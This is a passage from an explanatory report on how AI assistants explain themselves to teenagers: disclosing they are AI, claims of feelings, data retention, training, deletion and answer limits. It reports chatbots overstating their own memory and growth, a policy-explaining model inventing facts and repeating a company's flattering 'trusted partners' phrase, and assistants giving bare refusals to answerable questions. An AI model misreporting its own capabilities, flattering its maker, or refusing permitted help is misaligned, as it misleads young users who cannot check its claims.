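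The safer reading of the helpfulness result is that adolescents found the transparent chatbot helpful, but probably somewhat less so than the other one. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles "similarly helpful", and a company would like to use this finding most because it suggests that a chatbot can be open about what it is without being less useful. But a non-significant result means only that the study couldn't rule out chance, not that the two styles are equally helpful. The gap in helpfulness was also larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a simple paired comparison would have found the helpfulness gap significant too. The reported test instead came from a model that took account of characteristics such as age and gender.

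The trust result is weak for a different reason. When Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with adjustments for earlier AI use and mental health diagnoses, they listed closeness, humanness and liking among the effects that remained, but not trust.

Adults who read such conversations reacted quite differently. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations in which the chatbot behaved in one of 16 ways, and showed them to 628 American adults and then to 3,646 adults in four countries. Companion-like behaviour, such as claiming a relationship with the user, made people like the chatbot slightly less and rely on it slightly less. In the American study, mentioning that it was an AI had the same two effects.

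The contrast with Kim's adolescents may be due to age, since the younger half of the American adults showed no significant dislike of companion-like behaviour. It may also be due to the wording, because some of these chatbots called the user "my darling" after explaining critical thinking, which few people of any age want. Either way, companies shouldn't assume that friendliness always appeals to users or that a disclosure is the only thing that puts them off.

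### The dispute over reminders

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and California has a similar rule, mainly for minors.

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper arguing that reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. People who are attached to chatbots already know that they aren't human, so they learn nothing from a reminder. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or turn the whole school against them. Stressing this could encourage them to confide more, which tends to strengthen attachment.

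They also think reminders could hurt. A lonely person may take comfort from a chatbot and be sad that it isn't real, and a reminder that interrupts the comfort could make the person feel more alone. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert* that a reminder might even increase the risk of suicidal thoughts for people who feel they have nobody else.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, felt "really sad" about venting to an AI for lack of anyone else to talk to. The participant felt this way without seeing any notice on the screen, so the remark shows that the sadness Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe is real, but not that a reminder would add to it. Their most serious warning is based on individual tragedies and on reasoning about what a desperate person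 might think. It justifies caution and research, but cannot be used to estimate how often such harm would happen.

Kim and colleagues recommend repeating reminders that the assistant is not a person, though they tested only a single conversation. They cite experiments by van Straten, Peter and Kühne in which a robot told children that it lacked human psychological capacities. The children then saw it as less human and felt less close to it. So such a statement can change how children see a machine, even if most of them already knew what it was. Reminders may also help because people don't always think about what they know, especially an hour into a role-play with a character who has a name and a family.

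The two sides partly disagree about what a reminder is for. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise reminders as a treatment for dependency, and they are probably right that knowledge alone won't cure it. For consent, a reminder only has to keep a teenager properly informed, which it can do even if she stays just as attached. But if the reminder distresses her, the company needs a better reason for it than repeating a fact she already knew.

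None of the experiments described here gave people repeated reminders and tracked the effects. Anthis and colleagues' chatbots mentioned being an AI only when it was relevant, and the people reading their replies weren't attached to them. Until someone runs a trial of repeated reminders, companies and lawmakers are guessing about the benefits and harms.

It is probably best to give the explanation early and calmly. Laestadius suggests that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and that researchers need to find out when to pause them. Reminders on a timer appear however emotional the conversation is. A three-hourly reminder will probably never appear if Hanna chats for 20 minutes the night before a test, but it may appear at the worst moment if she stays up until two in the morning because something terrible has happened.

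A teenager who is confiding needs different information from one who is signing up. Joel, who told a chatbot that he thinks he is gay, knew that it was not a person but wrongly concluded that no person would see what he wrote. Reminding him that he was talking to software could have made this worse, because that was why he felt safe. He needed to hear that people may read some of the chats. Any notice that tells a teenager "I'm not a person" should therefore also say that some of the people who work for the company that runs the product may see the conversation.

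Similarly, the persuasion experiment found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made the chatbot less persuasive. A notice seems more likely to make a difference when it tells people something they hadn't already worked out.

### When a teenager asks whether it is human

A teenager who asks "Are you a real person?" should get a truthful answer, and that answer matters more than any notice because she chose when to ask. There is little evidence on how reliably assistants give one. A scan of the conversations in the persuasion experiment found none in which the chatbot mentioned unprompted that it was an AI. In one conversation, it confirmed that it was an AI system after a participant challenged it for calling itself "I", which is reassuring but only a single case.

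The risk is greater when a chatbot plays a character. The instructions a developer places before a conversation can give the model a name, a home town and a past. When Anthis and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write conversations in which the chatbot claimed to have a relative, friend or partner, an automated check found the claim in 98% of them. One chatbot mentioned talking with "my sister" the other day. A short instruction was enough to produce these details of a human life, but this isn't evidence that the model would have lied, because it was writing both sides of the conversation and nobody sincerely asked it whether it was human.

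An assistant playing a character can claim to be human without deceiving the user, as long as both sides know it is fiction. Suppose Joel sets up a detective story, and his inspector asks a suspect played by the assistant, "Are you even human?" The suspect can say yes, because the question is part of the story. If Joel then types "wait, is someone actually writing this", he is asking outside the story and wants a real answer. The assistant should say something like, "I'll step out of the story for a second. I'm an AI, and no person is playing this character. Want to carry on?"

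If a user who may be under 18 asks whether the assistant is a person, and it is unclear whether the question is part of a game, the assistant should treat it as sincere. A false answer could mislead a child for weeks, which is worse than briefly interrupting a game. The assistant should do this even though a character's owner might object that it breaks the illusion users came for. Users who want the illusion can ask the assistant to resume it, but they can't ask for the truth if they don't know they are being misled.

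An assistant that honestly says it is an AI can still make false claims about itself. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked the claims of Lita, a companion chatbot they had built, against its records after nine of their colleagues had used it for about a month. Lita described itself as changing and growing through its conversations, but a programming error had kept two of its three memory systems from ever running the step that would have let them build on earlier observations.

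The nine users were sceptical of Lita's claim to have changed, and only one agreed with it. They were less able to judge its memory. On average they gave a middling score to the idea that it understood their interests, although the system behind this had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that people can judge how a chatbot talks but can't see whether the system does what the chatbot claims. The sample was tiny and all adult, but a 14-year-old is hardly better able to check. An assistant should therefore say "I remember you" or "talking to you has changed me" only if the developer has confirmed that the product does what those statements describe.

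### Speaking accurately about feelings

Nobody disputes that a program writes the replies, but whether such a program could have experiences is more controversial. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both AI researchers and the public about this question. An assistant that tells a teenager "I have no feelings" or "I care about you" is therefore stating as fact something on which informed people disagree.

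It is riskier for a chatbot to wrongly claim to care about a teenager than to wrongly deny having feelings. She may confide more than she otherwise would, or put off telling someone who could help, if she believes the chatbot cares. A false denial leaves her with a mistaken belief about a question in philosophy. This is a good reason for chatbots made for young people to avoid claiming feelings, even without certainty that they have none.

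An explanation can be accurate without settling whether the assistant has feelings, because a teenager mostly needs to know how to take its words. Kim and colleagues, for example, got both conversations from the same model on the same day by asking for different styles. One included "I care" and the other "AI doesn't experience feelings". Neither sentence was a report from the model about its inner life, so neither is evidence of what it feels. A 13-year-old can understand that the assistant writes "I care" because people set it up to talk that way.

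Other tempting statements are wrong for some products. "It doesn't do anything about you when you're not there" is true of many chatbots but not of Lita, which ran a routine every three minutes to decide whether to message each user. "It will always be here" is a promise no company can keep. New York's phrase, that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", is careful because it leaves open whether an AI might have some other kind of emotion. But a 13-year-old will probably take it to mean that the chatbot feels nothing.

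### Wordings that are warm and accurate

An assistant can be warm without making claims about itself, although the two chatbots in Kim's experiment make it seem as though a company must choose between kindness and honesty. A school nurse can be kind to a pupil without saying that she loves him. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which catalogues ways of making a program's text less humanlike, treats removing expressions of care as a separate change from adding a statement that the system is an AI. A writer can therefore keep the sympathy while making clear that the assistant is an AI.

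The table compares wordings from Kim's experiment and New York's law with some alternatives written for the same kinds of situation.

| Situation | Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A group ignored the user's ideas | "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." | Warm, but claims a feeling and makes a promise the company may break |
| The same | "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting" | Clear about being an AI, but stiff, and treats an open question as settled |
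| The same | "Being ignored like that hurts. I'm an AI, so I haven't been through it, but I can help you plan what to say tomorrow." | Sympathetic about the event, and accurate about the speaker |
| A scheduled reminder | The companion "is unable to feel human emotion" | Careful, but abstract and possibly hurtful in a sad conversation |
| First use | "I'm a computer program. I can sound friendly, but no person is writing this. People at the company may read some chats." | Plain, and prevents Joel's mistake; the last sentence must match what the company does |
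| The user asks, "Do you care about me?" | "I'm an AI, and I'm set up to write in a caring way. That isn't the same as a friend looking out for you. Experts disagree about whether AI could feel anything, so my words aren't proof. What made you ask?" | Honest about the uncertainty, and keeps the conversation open |
| The user says the assistant is the only one who listens | "I'm glad you told someone, even if it's an AI. You deserve people who listen too. Who could you talk to this week?" | Kind, but "I'm glad" claims a feeling; "It's good that you said it" avoids this |

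The last example shows how easy it is to include such claims by accident. People say "I'm glad" and "I'm sorry" out of politeness, and an assistant that avoided all such phrases would sound like the assistant that most adolescents liked less. These phrases probably do little harm. It is more important to avoid claims a teenager might rely on, such as that the assistant is worried about her, misses her, or will be there whatever happens.

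The answer to "Do you care about me?" is also long for someone who is upset. An assistant could give only the first two sentences of that answer, and explain the disagreement among experts if the teenager wants to know more. A 16-year-old who is curious about machine consciousness deserves a proper discussion of it, but one who asks the question at midnight after a row with her father probably isn't asking about machine consciousness.

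These alternatives are reasonable guesses, but teenagers may not take them as intended. Researchers could test them by improving on Kim's design. They could write a warm and an impersonal version of the same reply, each with and without the statement that the writer is an AI, to separate the effect of honesty from that of a cold tone. They could then ask the teenagers whether anyone would be thinking about the student that night, and who, as well as which version they liked.

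## Explaining what happens to a user's data

Hanna can know that no person writes ChatGPT's replies and still not know what happens to her own messages. The night before her algebra test, she types, "Mom and Dad were screaming again so I skipped dinner. Maya's basically stopped eating and I promised not to tell." Several things may happen to those two sentences once she taps Send, and some of them would be different in another company's app.

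### Storing the message

Hanna's message goes from her phone to computers that belong to OpenAI or its service providers, in the United States or other countries. No setting can prevent this, because the model can't answer a message it doesn't receive. ChatGPT also saves the conversation in her history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it stays until she deletes it, so what she writes at 14 could still be there when she is 24.

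Other companies set a time limit. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of October 2026. Microsoft also keeps chats with its assistant, Copilot, for 18 months by default. In 2025, King and colleagues found that Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had refused to let them be used for training and for five years otherwise, while Meta appeared to have no limit.

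Hanna could have used a temporary chat, if her account offers one. Temporary chats stay out of her history and the assistant's memory, and the company doesn't train on them. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. Hanna would also have had to open the temporary chat before writing, so she would have needed to know in advance that she was about to say something private.

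### Saving it to memory

ChatGPT's memory may keep a separate note, such as "Hanna's parents argue a lot". Where the feature is available, OpenAI turns saved memories on by default for teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's, though the setting may be off in some regions.

Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the note, so Hanna would have to delete both, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The button labelled "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, though it sounds like a way to delete the note. She can look at a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave things out, so ChatGPT may still remember something about her parents even if the summary doesn't mention them.

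In Gemini, deleting a chat is enough to stop Google using it to personalise later replies. A teenager who has learned this will probably assume, wrongly, that the same is true in ChatGPT.

### Who might read it

Suppose Hanna and her mother have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may then alert her mother to a serious concern about Hanna's safety. If the concern is self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers evaluate it first. Hanna's message mentions two people who aren't eating, so it could reach a reviewer, who would have to judge whether Hanna, Maya, or neither of them is in danger.

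An alert would briefly describe the kind of concern to Hanna's mother, without Hanna's words. Parental controls don't let parents read chats. Either Hanna or her mother can end the link, which stops the alerts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it. OpenAI may still contact parents after the link ends. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, from September 2025, the company said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the parents, and the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

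OpenAI's staff and contractors may open chats to investigate abuse, fix a problem, deal with a legal matter or improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Turning off Google's equivalent setting, Keep activity, stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still read some to protect Google, its users and the public. An assistant from either company would therefore be wrong to tell users that nobody reads their chats if they turn the setting off.

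Even with Keep activity off, a teenager could easily give Google a conversation she wanted to keep private, by accident, when she complains about a bad answer. If she sends feedback on a reply, Google collects up to 24 hours of her chats along with it. Trained teams review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them. That removes Hanna's account details, but it wouldn't necessarily remove Maya's name from the sentence. King and colleagues describe an investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material they saw.

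### Training on it

The companies differ most over training on teenagers' chats. In 2025, King and colleagues had to infer that OpenAI trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI's page on parental controls now confirms this for teenagers with linked accounts.

According to the same page, the settings a linked parent manages include the one for training, so Hanna can see it but can't change it. Few families will expect this. By linking the accounts to get safety alerts, Hanna gave up her power to refuse training, and her mother may not know she now has it. To refuse, Hanna would have to ask her mother or end the link.

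OpenAI's name for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", doesn't help either of them. King and colleagues criticise it as an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing.

Microsoft doesn't train on the chats of users under 18. According to its March 2025 notice, Google didn't save under-18s' activity unless they turned saving on. King and colleagues found that Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers had opted in, so their count of four developers that appeared to train on children's chats seems to include one that asked for permission first.

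The type of account matters too. OpenAI doesn't train by default on chats in ChatGPT Edu, the version it sells to educational institutions. If Hanna also had an Edu account, whether the same sentence was used for training could depend on which account she typed it in.

### Deleting it

When Hanna deletes the chat, it disappears from her screen at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already separated from her account and stripped of identifying details, and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

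The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a user who had just found out: "You're telling me my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted". OpenAI had also been keeping temporary chats. Its usual explanation of deletion had been accurate when people read it, but the order made it inaccurate.

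### What people think happens

Sonia Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova, who study children's lives online, distinguish between the data people give, the traces they leave and the conclusions companies infer. Hanna gave OpenAI two sentences. Using an app late at night also leaves traces. Gemini, for example, collects the type of device and the user's general location. From these sentences and traces, a company could infer that she is anxious, that her home is unhappy and perhaps that she has a problem with food. She chose to share only the sentences, but the inferences may be the most sensitive part.

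A company could also infer something about Maya's health from what Hanna wrote.

Direct evidence about how teenagers think their data is used is limited. The Dais' *(Gen)eration AI* (2025), a Canadian report, warns that young people may confide in an AI system without understanding how a company might use what they type. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 12 experts, not on tests of what teenagers know.

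The most detailed study of where people think their data goes when they use a chatbot involved adults. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people start booking a New York hotel with ChatGPT, which used Expedia's add-on, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service. The participants then drew diagrams of where their information went. The researchers identified four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot simply represented the company that made it.

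In one study, participants drew simpler and more consistent pictures of ChatGPT's system than of Gemini's, and they trusted ChatGPT's more. This is surprising, because booking through ChatGPT involved a second company and booking through Gemini didn't. People may worry less when they have a simple explanation of what happens to their data, whether or not it is complete. The sample was small and participants typed in fake personal details, so the study is a poor guide to how much people would worry about a real secret. But it does suggest that a user's feeling comfortable is weak evidence that she knows where the things she types go.

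### Why deletion, training and inference are hard to grasp

Most people learn what deleting means from objects and files. When Hanna tears up a diary page, the only copy is gone. But her message to ChatGPT may exist as a chat, a memory and a copy with her name removed, and each has its own deletion rule.

Training is harder to explain because it adjusts the numbers inside the model, known as parameters, rather than copying the message. Deleting the chat afterwards doesn't undo these adjustments. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user's data may end up spread across the parameters, where nobody can find and erase it like a record in a database.

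If ChatGPT has been trained on a teenager's secret, it is very unlikely to reveal it to a classmate who asks, but models do sometimes memorise pieces of their training text and reproduce them. She might wrongly imagine that her secret is now on file, or that it has vanished completely. King and colleagues note that isolating the effect of any one piece of training data is practically impossible, so nobody can give her a figure for the risk. An assistant could honestly tell a 13-year-old, "If we've already trained on your message, deleting it won't take it back out."

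Companies also reassure users that they remove identifying details. The Dais cites a 2018 study in which software matched about 80% of children to their supposedly anonymous records of physical activity. That figure doesn't apply to chats, which are a different kind of data, but the details in a message can also identify someone without a name. Hanna's classmates could probably recognize her just from the friend who stopped eating and the screaming parents.

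Inference is also difficult because nothing on the screen shows it happening. Hanna types the message and taps Send, but she never takes a separate step to share the conclusion that she is anxious. A notice could tell her, "If you tell ChatGPT you skipped dinner, it may later treat you as someone who has trouble eating."

### Notices, icons, comics and videos

A company that wants to explain all this has a choice of formats, and the evidence for them is uneven.

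The best-supported idea is to explain things at the moment they matter. In 2015, Rebecca Balebako and colleagues showed people a privacy notice for a quiz app at different times. Those who saw it while using the app remembered it better than those who saw it in the app store. Another team built PrivacyInjector, which places short extracts from a privacy policy next to the relevant part of a web page, such as the cookie banner. Its users made better decisions without becoming significantly more worried about privacy, which is a good result because a notice should inform people, not frighten them. The users still asked for less text and a clearer idea of how serious each threat was.

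Layered notices put the main facts on top and the details underneath, so they depend on someone choosing the right main facts. Research on shortened policies is mixed. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) cites one study in which highlighting the critical practices made people more aware of them, and another in which replacing well-known facts with more critical ones lowered overall awareness. A top layer for teenagers should therefore probably include the obvious point that the company receives what they type, even though most of them would say they knew it.

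Icons are quick to take in but convey little. Freiberger and colleagues left standard privacy icons out of their tool because each would only replace a word, and users would have to learn what it meant. They used green, yellow and red smileys to rate each policy instead. Most users liked these, but a few found them intrusive or emotionally loaded, and one said that "a sad face like that does something to me emotionally". A sad face could make Hanna uneasy about ChatGPT without showing her what the problem is.

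Comics and videos seem well suited to teenagers who read poorly. They can also show what a sentence can only describe, such as a stranger at a desk reading a chat. But none of the studies described here tested either format, so their benefits are plausible but unconfirmed. They are also slow to correct, because a company would have to redraw a comic or reshoot a video whenever it changed a setting, while it can change a sentence in a notice in minutes. It might be tempted to leave the old version up.

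The Dais recommends privacy dashboards for young people and alerts that appear as a product uses their data. Both are sensible, but a dashboard helps only those who open it. For most teenagers, the main explanation should be a short notice at the right moment, with a link to a layered page and a way to ask questions.

### Asking a language model to explain a policy

The natural way to find out what happens to your data is to ask the assistant. Freiberger and colleagues studied how well a language model answers questions about privacy policies. They used PRISMe, a browser extension that reads a website's privacy policy, rates it and lets the user ask about it. PRISMe ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

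Twenty-two people in Germany, aged 18 to 64, used the tool to examine a news site and PayPal, compare four online bookshops and then explore sites of their choice. None of them normally read privacy policies. They asked 368 questions in total, with one person asking four and another 46. They found the tool easy to use and agreed that they understood its explanations, but nobody tested whether they did. The first report on the project, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann's *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), takes its title from one of the participants.

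The researchers checked the answers and found problems in 60 of them (16.3%). They then changed the tool to search the policy for relevant passages before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and to decline to answer if it found too little information. They tested the new version on 339 of the original questions, leaving out those that depended on earlier parts of a conversation.

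| Problem | Original version, 368 questions | Searching the policy first, 339 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 5 | 0 |
| Reassuring, promotional language | 12 | 0 |
| Relevant facts left out | 12 | 5 |
| Answer too general to be useful | 8 | 2 |
| Question misunderstood | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed signals | 2 | 2 |
| Incomplete answer because part of the policy was missing | 13 | 0 |
| Links or page layout missing | 4 | 1 |
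| Wrong conclusion from the right passage | 0 | 1 |
| No answer given | not counted | 143 |

Seventeen of the 60 problems arose because the tool had an incomplete or plain-text copy of the policy, which a company explaining its own policy could avoid. However, the original error rate leaves out another problem. When a policy didn't cover a question, the model sometimes answered from general knowledge without telling the user, and the researchers didn't count this as an error if the answer was true.

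The model invented some facts. For example, it confidently stated that PayPal undergoes outside audits of its anonymisation, which PayPal's policy didn't specify. The promotional language it repeated may be more dangerous for teenagers, because such language can mislead them without being false. When asked where a user's data would go, the model said that TikTok shared it mainly within the company and with "trusted partners". It repeated that phrase from the policy as if it were a finding. A 13-year-old would reasonably take it to mean that someone had checked the partners.

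Searching the policy first eliminated the made-up information and the flattery, and 185 of the new version's 196 answers were correct and faithful to the policy. But it declined to answer 42% of the questions. The researchers judged that declining was right in 45 cases, where the policy didn't contain the answer, and acceptable in another 42, where the policy was vague. Another 13 cases were due to incomplete copies of the policy. In the remaining 43, the tool missed a relevant passage or the question required an understanding of the whole policy. For example, it couldn't answer a question about security measures, although the policy mentioned firewalls and encryption.

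A refusal is better than a false reassurance, but a teenager who gets two refusals in a row may stop asking. A company can reduce the number of refusals by writing policies that answer the questions people ask, because an assistant can't find an answer that the policy doesn't contain. The new version could also add general advice, clearly labeled as such, when the policy didn't fully answer a question. This made it more helpful, but the advice sometimes conflicted with the policy, so it still gave mixed signals.

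### When an assistant explains its own product

PRISMe explained other companies' policies and had the text of each one. An assistant that answers questions about its own product may not have the policy's text, and what the model learned in training may be out of date. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on people's conversations with Claude only if they had opted in. It then reversed the rule, so a model trained on earlier web pages could easily give the old one.

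Small changes cause the same trouble. Google's March 2025 notice called the main privacy setting "Gemini Apps Activity", but it is now called "Keep activity", so a teenager following old directions would look for it under the wrong name. Microsoft once told Copilot users that it would never train on files they uploaded, whatever their settings. According to a later version of the same page, Microsoft treats files the same way as conversations, so whether it trains on them depends on the user's choices.

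An assistant with the current policy could still give the wrong answer, because the policy describes what may happen to users in general and Hanna wants to know what will happen to her. That depends on whether training and memory are on, whether she has linked her account to a parent's, and whether the account is personal or belongs to a school. The model has this information only if the product includes it in the model's input. If Hanna asks "Can my mom see this?", a model without it might answer "No, this chat is private." A model with it could answer: "Your mom can't read this chat. She may get an alert if trained reviewers think you could be in serious danger, but it won't include your words."

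Companies have begun to let users ask an assistant about their own settings and data. A teenager can ask ChatGPT about the parental controls on her account, and a Gemini user who asks "What do you know about me?" can view a summary of what Gemini remembers. The usefulness of these features depends on the information the assistant draws on. OpenAI's memory summary can omit things, so ChatGPT shouldn't tell a teenager that the summary shows everything it remembers.

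When a user asks about her data, the product should give the model the current policy and her settings. The model should answer from those, link to the relevant passage and say when it can't determine the answer. For the few questions that matter most, such as who can read a chat and whether deletion is final, the company should write the answers and have the model use that wording. It should also retest the assistant on those questions whenever it changes a rule. Someone outside the company should check the answers for wording that flatters the company, because its staff may not notice that "trusted partners" is a sales phrase.

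No study described here has measured how often assistants misstate how their makers handle user data. A researcher could easily measure this by setting up accounts with known settings and comparing the assistants' replies with the facts.

### A notice for Hanna's message

Hanna is unlikely to ask anything at midnight, so the product has to show her an explanation unprompted. This just-in-time notice could appear when she taps Send, before the message goes into her ordinary chat. It is written for a case where training and memory are on, she has linked her account to her mother's, and her account offers temporary chats.

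> Before you send this
>
> This is about you, your family and a friend.
>
> - ChatGPT may remember it and bring it up later.
> - OpenAI may use it to train new versions of ChatGPT.
> - People who work for OpenAI may read it.
> - Your linked parent can't read it, but may get an alert if reviewers think you could be in serious danger.
>
> A temporary chat won't be used for memory or training. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.
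>
> You can also leave out your friend's name.
>
> Buttons: Edit message / Use a temporary chat / Send here

Every line depends on Hanna's settings, so the product must fill in each one from her account. If her mother has switched off training, the product must leave out the line about training, because Hanna will learn to ignore the other warnings if she sees one that is wrong for her. The notice leaves out the legal exceptions and the time limits for ordinary chats, which belong on a separate page linked from it. The buttons should be the same size and colour.

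Timing the notice is the difficult part, because an app can easily detect a picture upload but can only estimate whether a sentence is private. It will miss some private messages and interrupt teenagers over others that don't matter. They would soon start dismissing a notice that appeared every time they mentioned a parent, so the notice might appear in full once and then shrink to a small link.

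The line about alerts could also stop someone from asking for help. A teenager who reads that her mother may get an alert might delete her message and tell nobody. OpenAI could reduce this risk by explaining the alerts when the two of them link their accounts, so that the line doesn't come as a shock later. If her message suggests that she is in immediate danger, the product should offer help first and explain what happens to her data afterward. But if it never told her about the alerts, she would confide in it without knowing that her mother might be told, and she would find out during a crisis.

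The suggestion about Maya's name is the most modest item in the notice and probably the most dependable. OpenAI still keeps a copy of a temporary chat for a while, and deletion has exceptions. If Hanna writes "a friend" instead, nobody who reads the message will see Maya's name, even if the settings or rules change.

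## Explaining what the assistant cannot do

After ChatGPT gave her a confident reply, Hanna skipped a dose of the medicine that made her drowsy. No data notice would have stopped her. Even if she had remembered the warning in OpenAI's terms, she wouldn't have known what the reply might have got wrong or whom to ask instead.

### Five limits

A teenager needs to know about five separate limits, because each calls for a different response.

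A model writes wrong answers in the same assured style as right ones, so users have to check anything important elsewhere. *5 things to remember when talking to a chatbot*, a guide for teenagers from Science News Explores, describes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. A judge made the airline honour the policy, which cost it more than $800, but Hanna would have no such remedy for a wrong answer in her homework.

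An assistant can also miss context or danger. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, wrote messages from imaginary young people in trouble and showed chatbots' replies to 19 American social workers, therapists and others who work with this age group. In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot helped without mentioning the age gap. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, reports similar failures in tests by Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory. ChatGPT responded well when a tester mentioned cutting, but when the tester instead mentioned scars from "scratching" to cope, it suggested three skin products from a pharmacy chain.

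Both teams tested models from 2025, and newer ones may well catch these cases. But no model can take into account facts the user leaves out, such as the other tablets she has taken today. She has to supply them, and the assistant should ask for them.

An assistant isn't a doctor, therapist or lawyer. It might have more information about drugs than a teenager's doctor, but the doctor can examine the teenager, read their records and be held responsible for a mistake. When a decision needs any of these, the teenager should take it to a professional.

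An AI assistant can't promise secrecy, since people at the company may read some chats, and a teenager shouldn't count on it to act in an emergency. OpenAI may alert a linked parent, and Cha and colleagues describe a newer feature that lets users name a trusted adult for the assistant to notify about a risk of self-harm. Neither alert replaces an ambulance, so someone who has taken too many tablets has to phone for help or get a person nearby to do it.

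Assistants sometimes refuse because of a rule, even though they are able to answer. An assistant that replies "I can't help with that" to a question about alcohol could probably explain what alcohol does. A teenager who takes the refusal literally may conclude that there is no answer, or that she shouldn't have asked. The survey by Bickham and colleagues asked teenagers what they do when a chatbot "can't or won't help", which treats inability and refusal as one problem. An assistant could be clearer by writing, "I'm not allowed to answer that here, but a school nurse can."

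### How far teenagers trust and check answers

Most teenagers who use a chatbot regularly think it is accurate. Bickham and colleagues asked 13- to 17-year-olds to rate a chatbot they used at least weekly on a five-point scale from "accurate" to "inaccurate". More than two-thirds in the United States, Brazil and France placed it on the accurate side. These figures leave out anyone who had stopped using a chatbot because of its mistakes.

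Fewer teenagers check the answers. The Google-sponsored survey asked, "How often do you check information from an AI chatbot against other sources?" Half of the Brazilians answered "often" or "almost always", as did 44% of the Americans and 26% of the French. People tend to exaggerate good habits, so the true figures may be lower. But some may rarely check because they ask only trivial questions, not because they trust the answers blindly. One French 17-year-old wrote that he avoided disappointment by expecting nothing from AI.

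It matters more which answers people check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, found that they often checked answers important to their work or personal lives and usually accepted the rest. This is sensible for people who can tell which questions are important, but Hanna thought hers was a minor question about feeling sleepy.

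In its March survey, Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds whether it is true or false that "AI can tell the difference between things that are true and things that ...". The researchers counted "false" as correct, and 35% chose it, while 42% chose "true" and 23% didn't know. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did hardly better, at 37%.

The answer key is debatable, however. Assistants often correct a user's false statement, so a teenager who has seen this has some reason to answer "true". She needs to know that they do it unreliably, but the survey had no option for that.

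This matters for health because, in the same survey, 60% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 75% of those aged 16 and 17 had asked AI about their health or body. Most young people would ask an adult first, but 12% would start with a chatbot, rising to 27% among daily AI users. Only about half had heard from a school or teacher how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

### What experts and young people want assistants to say

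The practitioners in Cha's study wanted chatbots to state their limits during the conversation as well as before it. One suggested the wording "Remember, I don't have all the context clues". This wording is better than a general admission that the chatbot can be wrong, because it gives the teenager a reason to add what is missing. Another practitioner wanted something like a nutrition label before first use. A third warned that a harsh reminder, like "I'm not your friend, go away", could make an anxious teenager more anxious.

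They objected strongly to bare refusals. A young person who has finally asked for help and gets none may decide that asking is pointless, so a chatbot that refuses should at least direct them to somebody who can help. They also wanted chatbots to put the most important point first, since many young readers would stop after a paragraph, and to ask questions before giving advice. They disagreed about how specific the advice should be. One thought a general answer about stomach pain was useless because the cause could be anything from anxiety to appendicitis, while another was uneasy about chatbots giving specific advice at all.

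In the tests Klein reports, chatbots rarely made the limits of their expertise clear. The testers suggested that a chatbot say it is not a mental health professional and "cannot assess your situation, recognize all warning signs, or provide the care you need". That is accurate, but a distressed 14-year-old would also need to hear who can do those things and how to reach them.

Young adults have asked for much the same. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 32 young people about a mental health chatbot in Australia. Those who gave their ages were between 18 and 30. Participants wanted an introduction explaining what the chatbot does and how it reasons, and most preferred short answers with more detail on request. An assistant could explain its limits the same way,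 with one sentence in the reply and a fuller explanation that opens with a tap. These are opinions about what would help. Neither Cha's team nor Poulsen's measured whether such statements change what people do.

### Four kinds of warning

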